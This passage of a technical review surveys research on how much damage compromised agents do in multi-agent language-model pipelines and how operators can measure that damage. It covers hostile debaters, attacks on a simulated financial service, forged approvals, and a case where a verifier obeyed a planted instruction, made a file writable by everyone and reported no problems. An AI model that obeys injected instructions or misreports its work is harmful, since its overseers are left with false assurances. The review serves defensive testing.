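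An agent that acts last also has power that it doesn't use while it is honest. C normally returns W's text unchanged, but it could return anything. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a worker correctly changed the permissions of one file. The agent assigned to verify the work then followed a planted instruction, made a different file writable by everyone and reported no problems. The orchestrator accepted the report without checking the file. A verifier with read-only access could not have changed the file's permissions.

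The same restriction would help in the reporting pipeline. Suppose the software let C choose only between publishing W's text and withholding it. C could still catch 80% of W's lies, but its damage measured by false reports would fall from 1.0 to 0. Its damage measured by correct reports withheld would stay at 1.0, because it could still withhold all of them.

### When contribution and damage coincide

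An agent's contribution equals its worst-case damage when removing it already produces the worst possible score. This is true of W if the operator counts correct reports, because the count is zero without W and can't go lower if W lies. It is also true of the coder in the programming team that Lu and colleagues tested, since every team without it scored zero. But the two are equal only for the score being used. A compromised coder could also write a program that deletes files, which would count only as an ordinary failure in the success rate.

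For other agents, the damage has two parts. One is the loss of the agent's useful work, and the other is the further harm it does by acting against the team. The reporting pipeline divides as follows when the score counts correct reports and removal means deleting the agent:

| Agent | Lost contribution | Further harm from lying | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 or R2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
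| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one agent could help or harm a three-agent debate about difficult mathematics problems. Two of the agents always ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. The third was an honest agent on the same model, an honest agent on a different model, or a hostile agent on that different model. At the end of the debate, the honest agents were right 42% of the time when the third agent ran on the same model, 71% when it was honest and ran on the different model, and 22% when it was hostile.

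Turning the honest newcomer hostile therefore does 49 points of damage, 29 from losing its help and 20 from further harm. Both figures are measured against an ordinary agent in the same seat, not an empty one. The lost contribution accounts for more than half of the damage here, but the further harm is too large to ignore.

Nilayam and colleagues put more weight on a different measure, the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. It was 89.1% with the ordinary agent, 35.2% with the honest newcomer and 90.0% with the hostile one. Loss of help accounts for 53.9 points of the gap between the two newcomers and further harm for only 0.9, so almost all of the damage looks like lost contribution.

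That conclusion holds only if we ignore how often the agents changed their answers. They did so at 12.3% of opportunities in the ordinary debate and 44.2% in the hostile one. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11% to about 40% of all opportunities, even though they made up nearly the same share of changes in both debates.

The choice of measure affects whether the newcomer is worth adding. Nilayam and colleagues divide the lost help by the total damage to get a break-even point, the chance of hostility at which the expected benefit disappears. This break-even point is 98% by their measure but 59% by final accuracy.

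### HARP and the spread of harm

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, studied security compromises in a simulated financial service. It had seven specialist agents, including a risk assessor, a fraud detector and a customer service agent that could transfer money. A router called the specialists, and a final gate approved or rejected each request. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini. The researchers ran each query once normally and once under attack, starting from the same database, and compared the two runs.

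They used a set of rules and two AI judges to score how much each agent's output differed between the runs. Local harm is the total score for the agents or channels under attack, and global harm is the total for all participating agents. Amplification is global harm divided by local harm. They also gave each attacked run an impact score from 0 to 1, based on faults such as using the wrong account or approving a request that the gate should have rejected.

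Without any defense, the four kinds of compromise gave these averages:

| Compromise | Attack success | Impact | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.0% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several agents working together | 68.7% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Shared information | 70.7% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 60.4% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

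Corrupting shared information succeeded most often, delayed attacks had the greatest impact, and compromising one agent produced the highest amplification. Corrupting shared information succeeded in 106 of 150 attempts, against 103 successes for several agents working together, a difference too small to mean much. The lead of delayed attacks in impact is more convincing, because every delayed scenario scored at least 0.44 and no other scenario scored above 0.41. A defender who ranked compromises by success rate alone would therefore have missed delayed attacks, the most harmful kind.

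The amplification figures need more caution. If *L* is local harm and *S* is the change in the agents not under attack, then

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{L + S}{L} = 1 + \frac{S}{L}$$

When *L* is small, the ratio can be large even if *S* is modest. Agents also vary randomly between runs, and the formula doesn't subtract this variation. If the attacked agent changes by 0.16 and each of five other agents changes by 0.05 through chance alone, the ratio is about 2.6, although no harm has spread.

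The amplification ratio can also fall without any drop in global harm. In the scenario with a compromised financial analyst, global harm was 0.55 both with no defense and with the researchers' own guard. The guard raised local harm from 0.16 to 0.36, so the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Local harm probably rose because the guard replaces suspicious output with a blocking message, which also differs from the normal output.

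Attack success in the same scenario fell from 44% to 6% while global harm stayed the same. "Harm" here means change of any kind, so the measure has the same weakness as CAIR, where a safe refusal counted as influence.

Attacks can also succeed when the amplification ratio is low. In one scenario with delayed attacks on the portfolio manager and the financial analyst, every attack succeeded and amplification was exactly 1.0. The attacked agents gave the bad advice themselves, so the attacks could succeed without spreading to other agents. The ratio also tends to fall as an attacker takes over more agents, because more of the change counts as local. If every agent is under attack, the ratio must equal 1.

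Subtracting local harm from global harm avoids dividing by a small number. Compromising one agent still produces the largest difference, at 0.65, compared with 0.44 for shared information and about 0.35 for the other two. Rahman and colleagues' finding that a single compromise spreads widely therefore still holds, but the size of the ratio shouldn't determine which agent to guard.

The three tests with one compromised agent are more relevant to that decision. When the risk assessor understated risk, 88% of attacks succeeded and the impact was 0.31. When the customer service agent redirected transfers, 42% succeeded and the impact was 0.17, even though this agent moves the money. The attacks differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each agent's role. The results do fit the argument about checkers, since an honest risk assessor changes nothing when it approves a legitimate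 transfer. But Rahman and colleagues did not measure each agent's contribution, so their results can't show how closely contribution and damage are related.

### A corrupted agent that does not control the outcome

An attacker can also take complete control of an agent without gaining any control over the outcome that matters. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline in which a Supervisor passed tasks to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor, which could change a database of emails. The study ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each.

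The main attack replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything, so the rate of compromise was 100% by design. The Executor carried out every unsafe task when there were no further checks, but none once authorization checks were added, and it still completed every safe task. Measured by unsafe actions, the checks prevented all the damage even though the Validator was just as compromised.

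The authorization combined a signed token, which showed that an approval was genuine, with a separate policy check on whether the action was allowed. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the signing key. Under that assumption, in a smaller test with one run of the 60 tasks, the token alone stopped nothing, while the policy check alone worked as well as both together.

The 0% figure is only weak evidence of how well such a policy would recognize new dangers. The main policy used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it could not be wrong. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe actions, but they had written both the list and the tasks. The study also used only one model and one pipeline.

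Authorization can prevent an action but can't make one happen, so a compromised Validator could still reject everything and cause a 100% loss of completed legitimate tasks. The study's other attack caused part of this loss. The researchers planted a forged approval in a document, and the Validator treated it as suspicious and blocked 59.3% of the safe tasks without authorization in place and 49.1% with it. No unsafe action went through in either case.

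Review agents can also limit an attacker's control, though less reliably than a fixed rule. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) replaced legitimate agents with hostile ones in a ten-agent pipeline. Other agents accepted and passed on the hostile output in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model. Accuracy fell less than under the study's other attacks, because review agents filtered out some of the bad output. Even so, the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks.

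### Faulty agents in different team structures

Early researchers looked for a team structure that would limit the damage from any faulty agent. Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical teams, which they recommended.

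The comparison included only two systems of each kind, and the faulty agent's job differed between them. In one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters whose answers went to a judge, while in the linear systems it wrote the code. The judge could use the other debater's answer, so redundancy may explain the result just as well as hierarchy does. Huang and colleagues also attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

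Later work supports the redundancy explanation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with faulty messages, the flat workflow succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. The earlier paper ranked hierarchical above flat, but the two papers use these names differently. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy had a supervisor and a single worker, so only their flat workflow had a second source of evidence. The advice to use a hierarchy is therefore incomplete without the condition that the agent at the top receives independent information.

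A team's resilience depends on its agents' prompts and its task as well as its structure. *ResMAS* (2026) compared teams with the same number of agents and links and found a hierarchical layout more resilient than a centralized one, but rewriting the agents' prompts also increased resilience significantly. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested seven-agent networks in which one to six agents were malicious. On school mathematics problems, one measure of accuracy ranged from 69% to 87%. On a test of responses to safe and unsafe requests, it ranged from 34% to 94% and depended heavily on the topology.

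Huang and colleagues also compared faulty agents within the same team. MetaGPT, a simulated software company, solved 22.0% of programming problems when its product manager was faulty and 26.8% when its coder was. *Agent That Matters* found that the product manager was indispensable on the same set of exercises, so the agent that contributes more also seems to do more damage here. The evidence is weak because the two results differ by only about eight of 164 problems. In Camel, a team of two, the agent that gave instructions also did slightly more damage than the one that followed them.

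Inserted errors sometimes improved a team's results. One debating system's evaluations of text improved by up to 12.1%, and an obvious mistake sometimes led other agents to recheck the work and fix older errors too. In some programming teams, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Subtle errors may therefore do the most damage, and a test that uses only obvious ones can greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

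## Which measures have been shown to predict damage?

To test whether a measure predicts damage, a researcher uses it to rank the agents beforehand, compromises each agent in turn while the others behave normally, and compares the ranking with the damage from each attack. Every agent should face the same kind of attack, prepared with the same effort.

The measures should also be compared with choosing an agent at random. In the reporting pipeline, with false reports as the score, a randomly chosen agent does average damage of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.0)/4 = 0.55. Deletion, Shapley values for contribution, and betweenness all rank W first, and W's damage is 0.2. Katz centrality ranks the retrievers first, and their damage is 0.5. An operator who could guard only one agent would do better on average by choosing at random than by following any of these four measures.

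One small pipeline can't show whether a measure predicts damage, because a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, and about 12% of those rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking. Convincing evidence requires many pipelines or large teams.

### An early test on learned agents

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward. These agents are usually small neural networks that choose moves, not language models that write messages. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's importance as the change in the team's reward when that agent acts at random.

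Trying this with every agent at every step would take too many runs. The EMAI method instead trains a second set of networks, one per agent, that select at each step which agents' actions to replace with random ones. The training favors replacing as many actions as possible while changing the team's total reward as little as possible. An agent whose actions these networks rarely replace gets a high importance score.

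Chen and colleagues tested the scores on seven tasks, including StarCraft battles and simulated football, with 500 games per experiment. They first made the top-ranked agent act at random and divided the change in reward by the change when a randomly chosen agent did so instead. For example, if the reward fell from 20 to 12 with the top-ranked agent and from 20 to 15 with the randomly chosen one, the ratio would be 8/5 = 1.6. EMAI had the highest ratio in every task. In the battle with the most agents, the three rival methods had ratios near or below 1, so they did no better than choosing an agent at random.

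This first test partly repeats the definition of importance, since both use random actions. The second test is more informative. It distorted what the top-ranked agent could see, and reward again fell most in all seven tasks when EMAI had chosen the agent. In the largest battle, reward fell by 1.41 with EMAI's choice and by at most 0.48 with a rival method's.

EMAI could pick a different agent at every step. In one football game, its choice moved from the player running with the ball to the one who received the pass and then to the one who shot. An operator who has to guard the same agent for a whole run needs a single ranking for that run. The experiments also did not measure how much damage the lower-ranked agents could do, and distorted vision is milder than control by an attacker who wants the team to lose.

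### The strongest test: large simulated teams

Later work addressed several of these gaps. Li and colleagues, whose definition of the most damaging agents appeared in the first section, kept the same agents compromised for a whole game and trained them to make the team do as badly as possible. They tested teams of 50 to 400 agents in three simulations. In Battle, two teams fight on a grid. In Taxi, cars spread over a map look for passengers. In the Vicsek model, agents move by fixed rules, like birds in a simulated flock.

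Training a new attack for every possible group of agents would be far too slow. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the result of an attack from recordings of the honest team:

1. From the recordings, they learn each agent's action values, *Q*ᵢ. An action's value is the total reward to expect after agent *i* takes it, given the agent's position and the average behavior of its teammates.
2. They describe an attack with two numbers. The first, εᵢ, is 1 if the attacker fully controls agent *i* and 0 if the agent is honest. The second, ξ, is the share of the team that the attacker controls.
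3. They learn a worst-case value for each agent by subtracting a penalty at every step.
4. They add agents to the attacker's group one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the team's average worst-case value the most.

The worst-case value in step 3 satisfies, on average,

$$V_i = r + \gamma V_i' - (\varepsilon_i + \xi + \varepsilon_i \xi)\,\lVert Q_i \rVert$$

Here *r* is the reward at the current step, *V*ᵢ′ is the value at the next step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Without the penalty, the formula would give the ordinary value of the agent's situation. The three terms in the brackets stand for the agent's own hostile behavior, its teammates' hostile behavior, and the combination of the two. If an attacker controls 4 agents out of 100, they add up to 0.04 for an honest agent and 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08 for a compromised one.

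The last factor, ‖*Q*ᵢ‖, measures the size of the agent's action values. It comes from a standard result in optimization. If an attacker can shift the agent's choices only within a fixed distance, the largest possible loss is that distance multiplied by ‖*Q*ᵢ‖. This calculation replaces a search through all possible attacks.

Oddly, the penalty depends on how large the action values are, not on how much they differ. Suppose one agent has two actions worth 10 each, and another has one worth 10 and one worth 0. The first agent does no harm by switching actions, while the second can lose 10. The size measure used in the experiments adds up the values, so it is 20 for the first agent and 10 for the second. The estimate still worked well, probably because an agent that can get a lot of reward usually has a lot to lose.

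Li and colleagues compared this way of choosing agents, and a second version that learns which agents to choose, with five other selection methods. They trained the attack in the same way whichever method had chosen the agents, so the results reflect the choice. Three simulations, two team sizes and three numbers of compromised agents gave 18 tasks. Each of the two versions did more damage than all five rivals in 17 of them. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

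| Task | Random choice | Degree centrality | Best other rival | One at a time | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 18 of 144 compromised | 731 | 693 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Taxi, 36 of 100 compromised | 884 | 868 | 794 | 770 | 652 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 compromised | 172 | 141 | 141 | 154 | 187 |
| Vicsek, 140 of 400 compromised | −480 | −441 | −410 | −391 | −303 |

Lower scores mean more damage in Battle and Taxi, but higher scores mean more damage in the Vicsek model. The scores are comparable only within a row. The new method lost only on the task in the third row, where degree centrality beat both versions.

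The predicted values also correlated with the rewards after real trained attacks. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, was 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi. This is the best evidence that a score computed without any attack can predict damage. It is weaker evidence about single agents, because all 18 tasks involved groups of at least four agents.

### Why the crowded center was the wrong target

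Compromising the agents with the highest degree centrality did more damage than compromising randomly chosen agents in 15 of the 18 tasks, but the gap was usually smaller than the variation between runs with random choice. Li and colleagues built each graph by linking any two agents that could see each other, so the agents with the most links are those in the middle of a crowd. In Battle, these agents are away from the fighting. The agents at the front meet the enemy and earn most of the reward, so compromising them does more damage.

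In Taxi, passengers appear more often near the center of the map, so an agent with many neighbors is also likely to be somewhere valuable. Degree centrality did better there. With 4 or 16 compromised agents, choosing them by degree centrality led to scores 18% to 44% lower than choosing them at random. The graph helps when the well-connected agents also hold the valuable positions, but it doesn't show whether they do.

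The method may not work as well for pipelines of language models, because its formula includes the share of teammates that are compromised but not which ones. That is a reasonable simplification for a hundred taxis. But in the reporting pipeline, a compromised R1 and a compromised C have very different effects on the result, and an average over teammates would hide the difference.

The method also has to use recordings of a well-behaved team to learn how much damage bad actions do. These recordings can cover most of a simulated soldier's moves because there are few of them, but a language model can write any message, and recordings of honest runs contain no examples of lies. Simulated games also give rewards throughout, whereas many pipelines get one score at the end.

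Perhaps the most important difference is that contribution and damage were correlated in these simulations. Li and colleagues observe that agents in good positions were more valuable and more vulnerable. A method that looks for agents with a lot of reward at stake would probably miss a checker like C.

### Tests on pipelines of language models

Jiang and colleagues ran a test close to the standard one with language models. Their method, described earlier, traces the points a finished answer earned back through the messages and uses the Shapley formula to divide the credit. They computed this credit for honest runs of four five-agent pipelines, with 50 cases each. They then inserted weak, medium or strong errors into one agent at a time and measured how far the final score fell. They also removed each agent in turn.

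Their results make it possible to ask how well three different rankings match the damage from strong errors. The Spearman correlations are:

| Pipeline | Traced credit | Removal | Damage from weak errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning with tables | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Applying legal rules | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Medical safety | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
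| Average | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Traced credit and removal both predicted damage well, but four pipelines are too few to say which is better. Both worked even better for choosing a single agent to guard. In three pipelines, the most damaging agent ranked first on both measures. In the medical pipeline, the agent with the most traced credit did 97% as much damage as the most damaging agent, and the agent ranked first by removal did 91% as much.

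The damage from an agent's weak errors was a poor guide to the damage from its strong ones. In the pipeline for reasoning with tables, the agent that looked up the values accounted for about 5% of the damage from weak errors and 53% of the damage from strong errors. A weak error may not change the final answer, so its effect depends on small details of the case. An operator who tests agents only with weak errors could easily protect the wrong agent.

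The correlations are high partly because of how Jiang and colleagues built the pipelines. The last agent only passed text along, so it had no credit and did no damage. Excluding this easy match lowers the average correlation from 0.87 to 0.75 for traced credit and from 0.82 to 0.65 for removal. Later agents also could not freely reconstruct missing information, which limited the backup problem.

Under a looser version of this design, the ranking no longer predicted damage. In a chain of five agents, almost every agent could ruin the result when deliberately attacked, including the last two, which had little credit. In another pipeline, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. This formatter had very little credit, but attacking it caused a large loss. The checker in the reporting pipeline showed the same pattern, which appeared here with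 real language models.

### Ranking links instead of agents

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *MESA*, but they ranked the communication links between agents rather than the agents themselves. They corrupted the messages on one link at a time, using the same false goal for every link in a task, and counted the tasks that changed from right to wrong. In a customer service system, the most damaging 20% of links accounted for 59% of the successful corruptions, so a good ranking could save a defender a lot of work.

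MESA scores each link by averaging eight rankings. Six are based on the graph, using measures such as how many shortest routes include the link. The other two are based on how much accuracy falls in honest runs when the researchers delete the link or replace its messages with uninformative filler. They measured these effects on half of the tasks and tested the ranking on the other half.

The test measured the share of successful corruptions that entered through the top-ranked 10% of links in customer service. The share was 15.5% for a random choice, 16.9% for the graph rankings alone and 33.9% for MESA. A perfect ranking would have reached 39.6%. Random choice exceeds 10% because the number of links is rounded up, so the top 10% of a four-link chain is one link, a quarter of the chain. The graph rankings alone closed about 6% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking, while MESA closed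 76%.

Most of the benefit came from the two removal tests. A ranking with weights fitted to the results of real attacks scored 0.641 for coverage over all budgets when it used only the removal tests, and 0.473 when it used only the graph. MESA's simple average scored 0.650 without using any attack results.

Removal worked well here because each role in the customer service system held different facts. If one agent has the purchase record and another has the refund policy, deleting either agent's messages can spoil the decision, and so can falsifying them. In a programming team where every agent read the same specification, MESA covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful corruptions than random choice did. In two randomly generated networks with many alternative routes, its average correlation with damage was 0.19, and most individual correlations were indistinguishable from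 zero.

A ranking of links can also miss an agent with power over the final result. In the reporting pipeline, C's ability to publish isn't a link between agents, so MESA would not rank it. A compromised agent can also falsify all of its outgoing messages at once, and the damage from each link alone doesn't show how much damage the false messages could do together.

### Separating the target from the attack

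Researchers can also calculate Shapley values from the compromise game described earlier. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for hierarchical teams and found that a few agents had most of the influence, and that which agents these were depended on the task. These values summarize damage that has already been measured, so they count as a prediction only if they are calculated on one set of tasks and tested on another.

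Another problem arises when a study tests a new way of choosing targets together with a new attack. Suppose the new attack succeeds 60% of the time on the chosen agents, while an older attack succeeds 10% of the time on agents picked by intuition. The difference could come from the choice of agents, the attack or both. To tell which, the study would also have to run the new attack on the agents picked by intuition. If that attack succeeded 58% of the time there, the new way of choosing targets would have added almost nothing.

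In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured the strength of an attack, so they chose the compromised agents at random to keep a lucky choice from inflating the result. A test of a ranking instead has to hold the attack fixed and vary which agents are compromised, as the tests on the large simulated teams did.

### What remains untested

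No published study appears to have run output changes, removal, Shapley values and centrality on the same language-model pipelines and compared all of them with measured damage. The evidence for each measure comes from different systems:

| Measure | Tested against damage | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile change to an agent's output | Measures the damage from that particular attack directly | Other attacks would rank the agents the same way |
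| Mild error in an agent's output | Average correlation of 0.60 with damage from strong errors in four pipelines | The same weakness would appear in other pipelines |
| CAIR | No test with compromised agents; the guardrail test concerned toxic text | Agents that change the final text most would do the most damage |
| Removal | Average correlation of 0.82 in four pipelines; useful for ranking links when agents hold different facts | It would miss a dangerous checker in most real pipelines |
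| Shapley value for contribution | Average correlation of 0.87 for traced credit in four pipelines; failed for a final formatter | Shapley values from full reruns would perform similarly |
| Shapley value for compromise | Computed from damage, so not a separate prediction | Values from old tasks would identify dangerous agents in new ones |
| Centrality | Slightly better than random choice in simulated teams and for links | The large gap between hub and leaf would hold for other roles and tasks |
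| Learned worst-case value | Correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 in simulated teams | It would work for language models at all |

EMAI is missing from the table because its importance scores, like the learned worst-case values, come from simulated games and have no counterpart yet for language models.

Lu and colleagues come closest to covering all the measures in one study, but they did not compromise any agents. Removing an agent lowered the success rate in 91% of their cases, though the effects were usually small (median 0.026). Nobody has tested whether these agents would also do little damage under an attacker's control, so the small effects don't show that most of them are harmless.

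Testing whether an agent's contribution predicts the damage it does when compromised would not require a study much larger than the original. For each five-agent team, Lu and colleagues already ran all 32 combinations of altered and unaltered agents. Compromising each agent in turn would add five conditions, plus the work of finding an equally strong attack for every role. The teams would need to include checkers and final editors, because contribution and damage are most likely to differ for those agents.

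## How should an operator measure control in a working pipeline?

No quick measure of control has been proven to work, so an operator has to test for damage directly, by making each agent give false information in a copy of the system and counting how often harm follows. The hard parts are choosing what to count and running enough repeats to tell a real effect from chance.

### Name the harm and trace the paths to it

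The operator should choose the outcome score before the first test. The choice of score can reverse the ranking of agents, and an operator who chooses after seeing the results may pick the score that confirms their expectations. The score should count specific harmful actions, such as publishing a false report, paying the wrong account or deleting a customer's record. As Liu and Li point out, reading a record and overwriting it can use the same number of tokens, but overwriting is riskier. The operator should give priority to actions that nobody can undo.

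The operator then lists the tools an attacker could call through each agent, the messages they could send, and the files and shared memory they could change. Important powers aren't always obvious from an agent's job title. In the crafting team that Lu and colleagues tested, only the validator could declare a task impossible, so an attacker who controlled it could make the team give up on tasks it could have finished.

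Using this list, the operator adds nodes to the communication graph for shared files, memory and each harmful action. For each agent, the operator deletes its node and checks whether any route still leads from outside information to the harmful action. If none does, every route passes through that agent. In the reporting pipeline this is true of W and C, so the operator should test them first. The graph should include every permitted link, because a compromised agent may use one that honest agents never use.

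An operator can use the map to decide the order in which to test agents, but not to rule any agent out. R1 isn't on every path, because one goes through R2 instead, but when R1 lies, the pipeline still publishes a false report half the time.

### Measure the noise floor

Before changing any agent, the operator should run the unchanged pipeline several times on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents on 500 tasks, ten times each without changes. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On one task, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote in one run that it would search for a class and in the other that it would check the source code, and only the second run succeeded. An operator who ran the pipeline only once after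 changing each agent could easily mistake a random five-point drop for an effect of the change.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise, and it can change the system the operator is measuring. One configuration's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The amount of noise also depends on the task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that detecting a 3.4-point gap between two methods for improving agents takes 5 independent runs on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A small pilot on the operator's own tasks is therefore a better guide to how many runs are needed than a figure from someone else's tasks.

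The operator can use the same stage to check the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and also includes changes with a known effect. In a pipeline, the operator could add a dummy agent whose messages nobody reads, and in a separate test replace the final report with a false one. If the dummy appears to do damage, or the test doesn't count the false report as damage, the setup is faulty.

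### Make each agent lie

In the main test, the operator replaces one agent's output with wrong but plausible content and reruns everything downstream in a sandbox with simulated tools. The content needs to be wrong because resampling the agent's honest output would miss a dangerous checker like C, and plausible because the other agents may correct an obvious error.

The operator should try the same number of candidate lies for each agent. Trying five lies for each of six agents on 40 tasks takes 1,200 runs. The operator then measures the most harmful lie for each agent on fresh tasks.

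A test that finds no clear effect doesn't show that an agent is harmless. The operator should decide in advance how much damage is tolerable, say five points, and clear an agent only if the whole confidence interval for the damage is below that limit. The result applies only to the lies used in the test.

The operator also needs to test some agents in pairs, because a backup can hide another agent's influence. *Compositional RL* (2026) found signs of this in groups of four models, where leave-one-out scores were lower than exact Shapley values in nearly every case.

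Agents with different jobs can also fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models may have the same weaknesses. The pairs to test first are therefore those that share a role, a model, a source or a password, and those in which one agent checks the other.

### How many runs does it take?

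Suppose harm follows in about half of the runs and the operator wants to detect a change of ten percentage points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two separate sets of runs with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a difference of δ, the number of runs in each set is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.01} \approx 390$$

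The table shows what this means for six agents. The last column anticipates a saving from running every condition on the same tasks.

| Test | Conditions | Runs at 390 each | Runs with pairing, 196 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 7 | 2,730 | 1,372 |
| Each agent and every pair | 22 | 8,580 | 4,312 |
| Each agent and half of the larger groups | 35 | 13,650 | 6,860 |
| Every coalition, for exact Shapley values | 64 | 24,960 | 12,544 |

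*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 7,605 trials for $227, or about 3 cents each, but puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. Testing each agent alone at 390 runs per condition could therefore cost from about $80 to $41,000.

A 10-point difference takes the most runs to detect when the rates are near 50%. It takes about 390 runs per condition there, compared with about 100 for a rise from 2% to 12%. Larger differences take fewer runs, and a fall from 50% to 20% takes about 36. Testing six agents can raise the probability of at least one false alarm to about 26%. Keeping that probability at 5% increases the 390 runs to about 605.

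### Where to save runs

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is pairing, which means running every condition on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. A hard task then lowers the scores of both conditions, so its effect largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing it would be twice as large, so pairing cuts 390 runs to about 196. This result comes from comparisons of ordinary models and may not hold for an attack that ruins some tasks and leaves others untouched, which is another reason to run a pilot.

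Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows when repeating a task helps:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\bigr)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and the two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. ω² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and σ² is the variance between runs of the same task. The operator runs each task *K*_A times under condition A and *K*_B times under condition B. Raising both *K*_A and *K*_B from 1 to 2 reduces the number of tasks needed by at most half, so the total number of runs never falls. New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeats, unless the operator has run out of tasks.

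The unchanged pipeline is an exception because all six comparisons use its runs. If all the noise comes from variation between runs, running it twice per task cuts the tasks needed from 196 to about 147 and the total runs from 1,372 to about 1,180. The extra runs also provide the noise floor.

Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. WorkBench has 690 office tasks built from 69 templates, so two tasks may differ only in a name or a date. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger. An operator with many near-copies of a task should treat them as a group when calculating the standard error.

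When there are too many coalitions to test, an operator can test a sample. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores an agent's tools, always tests removing each tool and then adds a random sample of other combinations. With eight tools and half of the other combinations sampled, this takes about 130 evaluations instead of 256. Shah also samples, but reruns a coalition each time it comes up, because reusing one noisy estimate would make the result look more certain than it is.

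Exact Shapley values need not take 25,000 runs either. That figure pays for a precise estimate of every coalition's success rate, whereas a Shapley value averages over all 64 coalitions, so their errors partly cancel. With six agents and the same number of runs per condition, the variance of a Shapley value is only a small fraction of the variance of a leave-one-out score:

$$\frac{1}{6^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{5}+1\right) \approx 0.072$$

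With about 28 runs per coalition, or 1,800 in all, the operator could therefore detect a ten-point Shapley value as reliably as a ten-point leave-one-out score with 390 runs per condition. But an agent's Shapley value can be much smaller than its damage. In the compromise game, for example, C's Shapley value is 0.40 and its damage is 1.0. Smaller effects need more runs, and an effect half as large takes four times as many to detect. Twenty-eight runs per coalition would also be too few to tell whether a particular pair is especially dangerous.

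### Stopping early

When C lies, every report is false, and fewer than 390 runs are enough to show it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise or further runs add little. The tool removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in nine tests, with the smallest reductions for middling scores. Bhardwaj used a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial, and needed 78% fewer trials. An operator who starts from a carefully calculated 390 runs will probably save less than the tool did, since a plan of 2,000 trials leaves more room for cuts.

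The stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals may fail when an evaluator keeps checking them and stops at a convenient moment. Checking an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time. For comparing two success rates with few trials, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a test that remains valid when stopped early.

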